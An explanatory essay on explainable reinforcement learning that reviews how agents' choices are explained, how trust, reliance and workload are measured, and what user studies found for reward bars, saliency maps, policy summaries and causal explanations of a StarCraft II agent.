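# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents: trust, accountability and work with people

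## What it means to explain a reinforcement-learning agent, and what explanation is supposed to achieve

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots, and to fine-tune the large neural networks behind many current AI agents. An agent's learned behavior is usually stored in a neural network as a very large set of numbers, which nobody can read as reasons for its actions. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) try to explain why an RL agent acts as it does.

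Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, date explanation in AI to the mid-1970s, when builders of rule-based systems could trace the rules behind a conclusion. A neural network has no such rules. Their example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators. David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, reportedly could not explain the move until he had gone through the program's calculations. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), interest in explaining reinforcement learning grew out of the explainable-AI project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The project began with other kinds of machine learning and later widened to include reinforcement learning.

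### A robot that takes the long way round

Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels to a packing station. At a junction, it can reach the station in four steps by turning left or in seven by turning right. It turns right because a second parcel for the same station is waiting on a shelf along that route.

In RL, the state is the information the robot's program receives at a given moment, here its position, its load and which shelves hold parcels. An action is one of the moves available to it. After each action, the program receives a new state and a reward, which is a number determined by the designers' scoring rules. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, delivering the first parcel adds 20 and delivering the second adds 10. The policy is the learned rule that gives the robot's action, or the odds of each action, in every state. The Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of the total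 future reward if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Turning left leads to one delivery in 4 steps and is worth 20 − 4 = 16 points, while turning right leads to both deliveries in 7 steps and is worth 20 + 10 − 7 = 23.

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula, which in simplified notation is

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

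where E stands for the average over what may happen, r₀ is the reward for taking action a in state s, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of the later steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The figures 16 and 23 assume γ = 1. With γ = 0.9 they become about 11.1 for left and 10.7 for right, and the robot turns left. One constant that nobody can see from the warehouse floor decides the route.

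The way these values come about adds to the difficulty. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far each correction goes. If all estimates start at zero, α and γ are both 1, and the robot repeatedly takes the right-hand route, the estimate for the last step is 29 after the first trip, which is 30 for the two parcels less 1 for the step. After the second trip, the estimate for the step before it is 28. The effect of the parcels moves back one step per trip and reaches the junction on the seventh, where the estimate becomes 23. That number contains no record of the shelf that produced it. When a robot's message or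 display states that it "expects" something later on the route, the word refers only to estimates like this one, and a neural network doesn't even store them as separate table entries.

The robot's camera software labels an image "person" or "shelf", and the pixels that tipped the decision can reasonably explain why it chose "person". Dazeley and colleagues point to several ways in which RL agents differ from such classifiers. An RL agent is in its present state because of what it did before, while a classifier treats each image as a separate case. The agent's reward may arrive many actions after the choice that earned it. People who share a space with the agent may also not know its goal, whereas a classifier's goal is to give the right label. Highlighting the far shelf on a map would correctly answer "why did it turn right?" but leave out that the parcel there is worth 10 points and the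 detour loses 3. Few methods explain whole chains of decisions. Saulières counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence, and suspects that habits from explaining classifiers are the cause.

### Kinds of explanation, and whether they are true

Most XRL methods produce one of four things:

- An account of what in the input mattered, often as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output.
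- An account of what the agent expects to happen, for instance "right: 30 for parcels, 7 lost to travel; left: 20 for parcels, 4 lost to travel".
- A summary of behaviour, put together from selected clips of the agent at work.
- A policy that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree with the branch "if the far shelf holds a parcel for this station, turn right".

The split into parcels and travel is an example of reward decomposition. As Milani and colleagues describe it, the designers divide the reward into named parts, and the agent learns a Q-value for each part. These Q-values add up to the full Q-value. The designers have to choose the parts before training starts. One common rule for choosing summary clips is to pick the states with the largest gap between the best and the worst Q-value. At the junction that gap is 23 − 16 = 7. On an ordinary stretch of the long corridor,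 where the worst move is one step back, it is 2, so the rule picks the junction first. The rule favours dramatic moments, as Milani and colleagues note, and does little to show how they fit together.

Any of this material can also be presented as a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this rather than that?" by giving only what makes the difference. It can also describe a counterfactual, a situation that did not occur. For example, if the far shelf had been empty, turning right would have been worth 13, and the robot would have turned left.

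An interpretable policy is simple enough for people to read, and it controls the robot directly. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, applied to a policy that people cannot read. A decision tree can be used for either purpose. Engineers may train the tree itself to act, or they may train it to imitate a neural network that stays in control, in which case the tree is a surrogate. Milani and colleagues warn that a surrogate is an approximation and may be wrong in situations that were missing from the examples it learned from. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual trade-off, in which simple policies come with accurate explanations but tend to perform worse, while post-hoc methods preserve performance but make a simple, satisfying explanation harder to get. Even a readable policy doesn't show the rewards that shaped it. The branch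 about the far shelf gives the robot's rule, but not the 10 points that led training to settle on it.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the decision. Suppose the warehouse staff read on a screen, "The robot turned right because the left aisle was busy." If this explanation is plausible but false, a worker who believes it will wrongly expect a left turn once the aisle clears. Some XRL systems can easily produce such explanations because they learn from people's explanations of actions and attach similar ones to the agent's actions. Milani and colleagues call the results rationalisations and caution that they may increase trust without justifying it.

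Faithfulness can be measured to some degree. Qing and colleagues describe a measure of how far the policy of a readable stand-in is from the original agent's. If an explanation covers particular decisions, a researcher can change the agent's actions in the states it marks as significant and see whether the total reward changes. Asking people whether they like an explanation doesn't measure its faithfulness. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of standard tests for XRL methods, leaves out human ratings partly because people favour simple explanations, so relying heavily on their judgements may reward persuasiveness. That seems right, but faithfulness alone would also be a poor target, because a full list of the network's parameters would be perfectly faithful without helping anyone understand the agent.

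### Five claims for explanation

Proponents of explainable reinforcement learning tend to give several reasons for it at once. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, write that explanation, together with causal reasoning, supports trust and accountability, and they propose it as a framework for collaboration between people and AI. Puiutta and Veith had earlier also cited user acceptance, fairness, legal duties and hidden faults. These are at least five separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

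The most basic purpose of explaining an agent is to improve people's understanding of it. In this literature, understanding an agent means having a mental model of how it works that is good enough to predict what it will do. Researchers can therefore test understanding by asking people for predictions, and *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes several such tests. A researcher can show people a new state and ask for the agent's next action, train several agents on different rewards and ask which goal the one on the screen is pursuing, or ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently. The next-action test is limited because the action may be easy to guess, a single action reveals little in a task of thousands of steps, and the test can't evaluate explanations that mention the next action.

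Another claim is that understanding an agent calibrates people's trust in it. Puiutta and Veith start from the premise that people do not use a system they do not trust, and cite transparency as a way to increase trust. Gyevnar and Towers set a harder goal, which is that a good explanation should teach people when to trust an agent and when to contest its decisions. Explanations would appear to meet this goal if people who had them followed the agent more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong.

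Explanation is also supposed to let people verify an agent and find its faults. Puiutta and Veith stress that an agent can do well on average and still be faulty. A convincing study would plant known defects, such as a robot that keeps counting the second parcel when the shelf is empty, and compare how many people find them with and without the explanation. It would also need to count false alarms, because people who suspect every agent will catch all the faulty ones.

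Explanation is also supposed to make agents more usable. Qing and colleagues call the lack of explainability the main bottleneck for using deep RL outside simulation. Their example is a navigation agent that sends a driver on an odd route without giving a reason. The agent may only be avoiding a traffic jam, but the driver cannot know that. In robotics, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) repeats the concern that robots which merely list their coming moves leave a "trust gap" and add to the operator's mental workload. A more usable agent should help people work better or faster, with fewer errors and bearable effort, and they should keep using it after the experiment ends.

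The last claim is that explanation makes someone answerable for what the agent does and helps people coordinate with it. Coordination is easier to test. Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's score, the time it takes, and the number of conflicts, such as two members blocking each other or doing the same job. A team can score well without any explanation, so the results have to be compared with those of a team that uses the same agent without explanations. Evidence for accountability would be an investigation, real or staged, in which the explanation helps investigators trace a bad outcome to its actual cause and identify a person or organisation that must answer for it, whatever local law takes that to mean. It is hard to see how a game score could show this. Faithfulness matters most here, because a plausible but false explanation puts the blame in the wrong place.

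No single explanation is likely to serve all five purposes. Gyevnar and Towers think that trying to serve them all at once is counterproductive, since what helps a researcher debug an agent may do nothing for an end user's trust. Many of the field's explanations have not been tested on people. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of 49 papers, and Saulières found them in 55 of 238 in a collection that runs to 2024, about a quarter in each case. The existing studies rely heavily on self-report. For explainable AI more widely, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results on trust, usability, understanding and task performance were often inconsistent. The survey attributed this mainly to differences in the studies' methods.

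### More trust and better-placed trust

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behavior. Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish them in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* because either can occur without the other. For example, someone may have to use a system they distrust. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not. The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on industrial automation, which aimed to help operators decide when to rely on their tools (*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, 2026).

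*From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, reduces behaviour to how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures the corresponding failures. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people switch to, and under-reliance is the share of correct recommendations that they do not switch to. People make an initial decision before they see the advice, which separates reliance from agreement that would have happened anyway.

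Suppose the robot's software now advises a human dispatcher, and consider 100 occasions on which the dispatcher had planned the other of two routes. The advice is right on 70 of them. The following figures are invented:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (of 70) | 50 | 65 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 30) | 10 | 25 |
| Advice followed in all (of 100) | 60 | 90 |
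| Best route taken (of 100) | 70 | 70 |

Under-reliance falls from 29% to 7%, and over-reliance rises from 33% to 83%. This would probably look like a success on a trust questionnaire. But the dispatcher takes the best route exactly as often as before, which is also how often the software would have taken it alone.

*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of work that combines people and AI, gives two reasons why explanations can push people towards wrong advice. Explanations can overload people so that they miss errors, and they can lead people to accept whatever the system proposes. Working through an explanation every time is tiring, and people fall back on a rule of thumb about whether to follow the advice. Even an accurate explanation can mislead. If the software wrongly counts a parcel on an empty shelf, "second parcel on the far shelf" is a faithful account of a bad decision,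 but it sounds as convincing as it would if the parcel were there, and the dispatcher has to check the shelf to catch the mistake. Explanations can also have the opposite effect. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as an effort that people weigh against its benefit. On that view, explanations help when they make checking easier.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that the direct test of calibration is to vary how trustworthy the system is and see whether people's reliance changes with it. XRL papers often use weaker tests. *ReShap* (2026) includes a sound prediction test, in which participants work out the agent's action from a readable policy, but its "trust calibration task" asks them to watch pairs of gameplay clips and rate their trust in each agent from 1 to 5. *CausalXRL* (2026) averages people's agreement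 with statements about confidence, predictability and reliability. Such ratings measure how much people trust an agent or its explanations. Assessing calibration also requires comparing them with how good the agent is.

Rating scales for understanding have a similar weakness, because people can feel that they understand an explanation when they do not. *Let people fail!* (2024) suggests that this illusion of explanatory depth may be why its participants were overconfident in the agents that explained themselves. Studies that measure appropriate reliance objectively have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results on AI advice of all kinds and kept 22 such studies. The interventions helped in seven cases, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six. Nearly all of the participants were novices, so the figures may not carry over to experts, and the review is not specific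 to RL agents.

### What an explanation costs the person who reads it

Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task and its displays demand of a person. An explanation can lower it by sparing people from guessing what the agent is doing, or raise it by giving them more to read while the agent keeps acting. Shorter explanations do not reliably lower the load. *Let people fail!* cites earlier work in which oversimplified explanations increased mental demand. Milani and colleagues add that some readable policies take effort to learn at first and suit cases where the long-term benefit justifies that effort.

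Studies usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and higher numbers mean higher load or, on the performance scale, worse performance. In the original version, people also compare the scales in 15 pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The score is then an average weighted by how often each scale was picked. The simpler Raw TLX is the unweighted average. Someone who rates the six scales 80, 10, 60, 30, 70 and 50 has a raw score of 50. If she picks them 5, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 1 times, her weighted score is about 65, so a reader needs to know which version a study used.

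Like the trust scales, NASA-TLX records what people report. Response time can be measured without asking them, and the two measures can disagree. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations reported a clearly lower workload on the Raw TLX, but their average response times hardly differed from those of people who received none. Gyevnar and Towers recommend recording response time because it is easy to do, but warn that it is very noisy. A person may answer slowly because they are confused or because they are reading carefully, and only the accuracy of the answer helps to distinguish the two.

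## Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game: more information, better descriptions, slower decisions

Reward bars show what an agent expects to gain and lose from each action, and saliency maps show which parts of its input those estimates depend on. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) gave people reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither while an agent played a small strategy game. They asked people to predict the agent's moves and describe how it worked, and they timed every decision.

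The researchers built their own game because people who watch a commercial strategy game attend to different things and miss important decisions. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision point, it must choose a quadrant and attack the object there, such as a fort or a town, which may be an enemy's or a friend's. The agent earns points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for damage to friendly objects or to the tank itself. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health. A large enemy fort may bring more points than a small one, but attacking it may shorten the tank's life.

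### One Q-value for each type of reward

Under reward decomposition, which separated parcels from travel in the warehouse example, the program receives a list of rewards after each action, with one number for each named type. This game had six types: damage to enemy forts, to friendly forts and to towns or cities, and the destruction of each. For each type c, a separate neural network learned a Q-value, Q_c(s, a), which estimates only the future reward of that type. The agent adds these values up for each action,

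Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

and takes the action with the highest sum. The researchers drew the separate values as bars, so that people could compare the actions type by type.

Suppose the tank has to choose between two enemy forts and the game has only three types of reward. The figures are invented:

| | Enemy forts | Friendly forts | Towns and cities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the big fort | +120 | −30 | −10 | 80 |
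| Attack the small fort | +70 | −5 | −15 | 50 |
| Difference | +50 | −25 | +5 | +30 |

From the sums, an onlooker can learn only that the agent will attack the big fort. The bars also show that attacking the big fort is predicted to gain 50 more points from enemy forts, which outweighs the extra 25 points lost on friendly ones, and that towns and cities hardly matter. If every loss on friendly forts counted three times as much and nothing else changed, the sums would be 20 for the big fort and 40 for the small one, and the agent would attack the small fort.

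Reward bars are faithful in an important respect, because the numbers on display are the same ones that determine the action.

### Saliency maps made by altering objects

To make the saliency maps, the researchers adapted a method from image recognition that changes parts of a picture and records how much the output changes. They altered whole game objects rather than single pixels. The software removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, made a big object small, turned a city into a fort, or raised and lowered an object's health by 30%. It recalculated the Q-value after each alteration. The more the Q-value changed, the brighter the object appeared on the map.

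In the example above, suppose that turning the big fort into a friendly one cuts the enemy-fort value from 120 to 15, while lowering the fort's health cuts that value from 120 to 110. The fort would have a saliency of 105 on the friend-or-enemy map and 10 on the health map. The software rescales these figures so that people can compare the maps. A map shows only the size of the change, not whether more health would make the fort a better or worse target.

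Four possible actions with six bars each make 24 bars, plus four totals. The software could compute five maps for each bar and each total, or 140 maps for a single decision.

### What people could describe

The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None studied computer science or had taken an AI course, though 97 had at least ten hours of experience with strategy games. After a 20-minute tutorial, they went through 14 decision points. At each one, they saw the map, predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw the agent's move and whatever explanation their group received. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words.

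The researchers scored these descriptions against four ideas, each worth 25%: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a little for finer points and took a little off for errors.

People who had both displays described the agent significantly better than the control group, which had neither (p = .005). Neither display alone produced a significant improvement over the control group. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, those with bars did better (p = .0123). The same comparison for saliency maps did not reach the usual .05 threshold for significance (p = .0858).

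Both comparisons include the people who had both displays, so neither shows the effect of one display alone. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from a single display. It gives good evidence that the two displays together helped, but weaker evidence that people needed both.

The content of the descriptions suggests that the improvement came mostly from the reward bars. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars, compared with 23 in an even split. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen the maps, but chance alone would produce 10 or more about 15% of the time.

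### The agent's exaggerated fear of harming allies

Eight people noticed something odd, and all eight had seen reward bars. The trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly object unless it had no other option. Yet the bars for friendly damage were often strongly negative even for attacks on enemies. The researchers called this "paranoia" and traced it to SARSA, the learning algorithm they had used. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the same experiment, give its update rule for each type of reward:

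Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s, a) + α(R_c(s, a) + γQ_c(s′, a′))

This resembles the Q-learning rule for the warehouse robot, except that a′ is the action the agent will take next rather than the best one available. During training, the agent made some moves at random to explore. The share of random moves fell from 90% to 10%, and some of them hit friendly objects.

As a rough illustration of the size of this effect, suppose two of the four objects on every map are friendly, hitting one loses the agent 100 points, and 10% of moves are random. The chance of randomly hitting a friend is then 5% per move, an average loss of 5 points. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, the losses from all later moves in an endless game add up to 45 points. The estimate still includes this loss after training, when the agent no longer makes random moves.

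So the bars accurately showed the numbers behind each choice, but they didn't correctly predict what would happen next. The tutorial had introduced them as the AI's prediction of its future score, and they were misleading when read that way. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues propose a remedy in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. They update the estimated value for each type of reward on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total value. They prove that this rule converges to the correct value for each type under the best policy when the values are stored in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, although a network version came close to the correct values in a small test game.

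The same researchers also used reward bars to find faults themselves. In a simulated moon landing, they found that the agent's decisions depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, and hardly at all on the reward for landing safely. Their cases and the eight participants are reasonable evidence that reward bars can expose faults, though only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars in the strategy game reported the fault there.

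### Where the extra information hurt

The prediction results were much less favourable to the combined display. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group improved with practice, and accuracy depended heavily on the situation. At four decision points, at least 75% of the control group, which saw no explanations, predicted correctly. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than random guessing. At decision point 4, 77% of participants were wrong, many because they expected the agent to deal with an enemy tank that threatened a friend. Most of those who were right had seen reward bars.

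At the 6th, 9th and 11th decision points, participants with both displays predicted worst and the control group predicted best. One member of the control group got the 6th right by picking the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both displays considered the tank's own health, then which objects were friends, then a supposed preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong quadrant.

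People who saw both displays also took longer than the time added by each display separately would predict. Suppose the control group needs 3 minutes for a decision, people with saliency maps need 4, and people with reward bars need 4.5. If the added times simply summed, people with both would need 3 + 1 + 1.5 = 5.5 minutes. In the experiment, the group with both displays took longer than the corresponding sum at every decision point. Some of their time went to answering extra questions about which map or bar had mattered most, but those questions can't easily explain the excess because the sum already includes the time spent on them. The excess more likely came from having to relate one display to the other.

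Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each later one. The group with both displays ran out of time 17 times (roughly 4% of decisions), while the other three groups together did so 10 times (less than 1%). The 2020 article also reports that the combined explanation imposed a disproportionately high cognitive load, as measured by NASA-TLX.

Some of that load may be useful. The article distinguishes between effort spent learning from an explanation, which is worthwhile, and effort spent working out which part of it is relevant. The better descriptions suggest that some of the effort was worthwhile, but probably not all of it, since the control group did best at three decision points.

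### Why describing and predicting came apart

Participants could earn marks for describing general tendencies, such as "the agent maximises its score", without explaining how the agent weighs a fort against its own health. But to predict what it would do on a new map, they had to know how it made that trade-off. They also had to predict before they saw the explanation for that map, so they could use only what they remembered from earlier maps.

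The marking scheme may have widened the gap. Its four ideas were the principles the designers wanted the agent to follow, including a preference for large, healthy targets. Someone who had learned that preference would earn marks for it at the end, but it would lead them to the wrong answer at the sixth decision point, where the right answer was the weakest enemy. A high score therefore shows that a person understood the intended strategy, but it is weaker evidence that they could predict the agent, which matters more to someone who has to work alongside it.

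Easy situations also complicate the comparison. Where a simple rule of thumb is enough, an explanation can only make no difference or lead people away from the right answer. Anderson and colleagues argue that pooling such different situations cancels out the effects, so they examined the decision points one by one. That is a sensible way to find out what went wrong, but the three low points were picked out of 14 after the results were in, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

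### Complete without being overwhelming

The design of the displays followed advice from Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They write that an explanation should be sound, meaning it does not present the system as simpler than it is, and complete, meaning it omits nothing important. It should also not overwhelm the reader.

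They tested the advice on a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. Forty people could see the words the program relied on and change how much each word counted, while 37 used a version without explanations. The people with explanations scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked, and the researchers found no evidence of a difference on the NASA-TLX workload scale. But they also had extra tools for correcting the program, so their higher scores may partly reflect what they learned by tinkering with it.

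Kulesza and colleagues could meet all three demands partly because they kept the program small. It sorted messages about as well with 10 words as with 50, so they started it with 10, which kept the complete list short. The networks in the strategy game take in seven 40-by-40 grids, or 11,200 numbers, so any explanation of them that people can read in a few minutes has to leave something out.

Juozapaitis and colleagues offer a precise rule for what to leave out, called the minimal sufficient explanation. In the example of the two forts, the big fort has one disadvantage, the 25 points lost on friendly forts. The rule looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs it, and the 50 points from enemy forts are enough. It then adds the disadvantage that makes this advantage necessary. The resulting explanation is "50 more from enemy forts, 25 less from friendly forts", without the 5 points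 for towns and cities. With three types of reward, the rule shortens the explanation only slightly, but some game-playing agents have more than ten. The rule guarantees that the remaining reasons justify the preference, but it doesn't guarantee that people will understand the agent better with the shorter list. The paper's case studies were aimed at experts.

Anderson and colleagues suggest, but did not test, offering explanations on demand, which would spare people who don't need help and give more to those who do. This would probably have helped at the easy decision points, but it relies on people knowing when they need an explanation. At the fourth decision point, most participants had a plausible reason for a wrong prediction and no obvious need to ask for an explanation. The eight who noticed the agent's exaggerated aversion to harming allies might never have opened the reward bars if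 its moves had looked sensible. A person working with an AI teammate in real time would also have far less than eight minutes to decide whether to look.

### Adding the agent's behaviour to the bars

Another response is to choose displays that complement each other better. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, which summarises behaviour by selecting states in which the choice of action matters most. They left out saliency maps because people in an earlier study had found them hard to interpret.

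Researchers trained agents with different priorities to drive on a simulated highway and to play Ms. Pac-Man. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. Online participants, 127 for the highway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man, judged which of two rewards each agent prioritized, or whether it weighted them equally. Some saw states selected by HIGHLIGHTS and others saw states sampled at random from the agent's play, in each case with or without reward bars.

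The bars helped in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and combining it with bars was no better overall than showing bars for randomly sampled states. Septon and colleagues report an exception for agents whose priorities were close together. For the driver with 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, people with both explanations were right 55% of the time, against 44% with bars on sampled states and 18% to 26% without bars. The 95% confidence intervals for the two higher figures overlap (41% to 69% and 34% to 54%), so the advantage may be due to chance. In Ms. Pac-Man, people with both explanations were right only 31% of the time in the equivalent case, about the rate expected from guessing among three answers.

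The test of the combination was not quite fair. Without bars, people watched short videos, but with bars they saw still images, which did not show what happened before and after each selected state. The researchers acknowledge that the task also suited the bars very well, because the bars are labeled with the same rewards that people had to rank.

The bars in this study also came from a learning method that Juozapaitis and colleagues criticise. The method updates its estimate for each type of reward as if the agent would afterwards pursue only that type. In their test game, an agent trained this way kept walking into a wall while next to a treasure, because its estimate for gold assumed that it would later go and collect gold, which it never did. Septon and colleagues checked that the method did not harm driving performance, but this doesn't show that the individual bars were accurate.

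*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) kept the video and used the same highway and the same kind of question. The video showed what the car did next alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then returned to its usual policy. This time, combining the video with reward bars helped. In a study of 115 people, those who saw both answered 64% of questions correctly, compared with 45% for those who saw only the bars and 42% for those who saw only the video. People may have been able to use both because the video showed the consequences of an action and the bars showed the values behind it.

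A second study let 49 people try all three versions. The combination again produced the most correct answers, 63%, yet 26 people ranked it last. Most people (28) ranked the video alone first, although it produced the fewest correct answers, 40%. The researchers suspect that the combination caused mental overload, and they propose letting users control how much they see at once. But if people choose the explanations they like, many may choose one that helps them less.

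## Causal explanations of a StarCraft II agent: does understanding bring trust?

Reward bars show how many points an action should bring, but not how it brings them. A bar for destroyed enemies can't show that a building helps win a battle by letting a player train more soldiers. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) built explanations from such chains of cause and effect, reasoning that people make sense of events in the same way. They asked whether the chains helped people predict an agent, and whether people who understood the agent better would also trust it more.

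### A causal graph with actions on its arrows

Their agent played StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which each side builds a base, trains an army and tries to destroy the other. In the researchers' simplified version, the agent had four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train soldiers and attack. Barracks produce soldiers, and supply depots raise the number a side can support. Nine variables described the game, including the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and soldiers, and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

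An action influence model is a graph that shows which variables affect which others, with each arrow labelled with an action. The arrows from depots and barracks to soldiers are labelled "train", because neither building adds to the army until the agent trains someone. Arrows labelled "attack" run from the army to destroyed units and destroyed buildings. No arrows lead out of these last two variables, which the model treats as the rewards.

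The researchers drew the arrows by hand. Their software then fitted an equation for each variable and action, using records of the agent's play. Each record held a situation, the agent's action and the situation that followed. After a "train" action, for instance, the software adjusted only the equation for training. An invented example of such an equation is

soldiers = 4 × depots + 3 × barracks

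This gives 10 soldiers for one depot and two barracks, and 18 with three depots instead of one. A what-if question like this can't be answered from the agent's own network, because the agent is model-free, meaning it learns which actions earn reward but not how the game responds to them.

### From an action to a reward

To answer "why did it build a supply depot?", the software starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. Here the arrows lead from depots to soldiers to destroyed units and buildings.

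In a larger graph the chain could be long, so Madumal and colleagues keep only the first variable that the action changes, the variable just before the reward, and the reward itself. For example, if a chain ran from minerals through factories, tanks, and tanks at the enemy's base to destroyed buildings, the short answer to "why mine?" would be "to have more minerals, in order to have tanks at the enemy's base and destroy buildings". A reader who doesn't know that factories turn minerals into tanks would have to guess the missing steps. The supply-depot chain is so short that the rule removes nothing from it.

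To answer a "why not?" question, the software compares the present situation with one that would have favored the other action. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build a barracks. The situation that would have favored a barracks differs only in having 3 depots. The software puts this difference and the rewards into a template. The answer is roughly that building a supply depot is more desirable, to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

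The sentence is less informative than the calculation that produced it. It leaves out the numbers 1 and 3. It also leaves out the soldiers, which makes it hard to see how depots relate to destruction. People in the experiment could at least see the relevant part of the graph next to the sentence.

To check the equations, the researchers used them to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), identifies a deeper problem, which is that the equations describe the game rather than the agent's policy. They explain why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. If a flaw in training made the agent build depots whatever the state of its army, the explanation would be the same.

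### Better predictions without a clear feeling of understanding

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put 30 in each of four groups. The control group saw only video of the agent and a description of the scene. The "relevant variables" group also read statements of the form "this action is likely to increase this variable", which come from an older method. The "abstract causal" group received explanations from the graph described above, and the "detailed causal" group received them from a graph that also contained the game's smallest, or "atomic", actions.

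Participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask as many "why?" and "why not?" questions as they liked. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned nothing, so the maximum was 16.

| Group | Mean score | Lead over no explanation | Lead over relevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal | 10.90 | 2.40 (p = .006) | 1.97 (p = .034) |
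| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 1.67 (p = .097) | 1.23 (p = .316) |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.43 (p = .930) | |
| No explanation | 8.53 | | |

(The leads come from the paper's own comparisons and differ slightly from the gaps between its rounded means.)

A lead of 2.40 points equals 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, only a little less than the control group. The researchers therefore rescored the answers without credit for "I don't know", and the result held. Under this scoring, the abstract causal group was right 68% of the time and the control group 53%.

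Users of the detailed graph did not score significantly higher than users given no explanation, but they scored only 0.73 points below users of the abstract graph (p = .735), which is weak evidence that the extra detail did any harm. The experiment also didn't compare shortened chains with complete ones, so it doesn't show whether shortening them helps.

In the tank game, reward bars and saliency maps together had improved people's descriptions of the agent but not their predictions. Causal explanations may have helped more with prediction here partly because this agent had only four actions, which tend to come in a fixed order. A player needs barracks before soldiers and soldiers before an attack, so a graph of these dependencies also shows roughly what the agent will do next.

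Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The abstract causal explanations scored higher than the relevant-variable explanations for completeness (by 0.87 points, p = .012), sufficient detail (1.01, p = .002) and satisfaction (0.74, p = .029). People with causal explanations could predict the agent better, but they did not rate the explanations significantly higher for helping them understand it (0.40, p = .316). Compared with no explanation, the abstract causal explanations scored significantly higher only for sufficient detail (0.75, p = .039).

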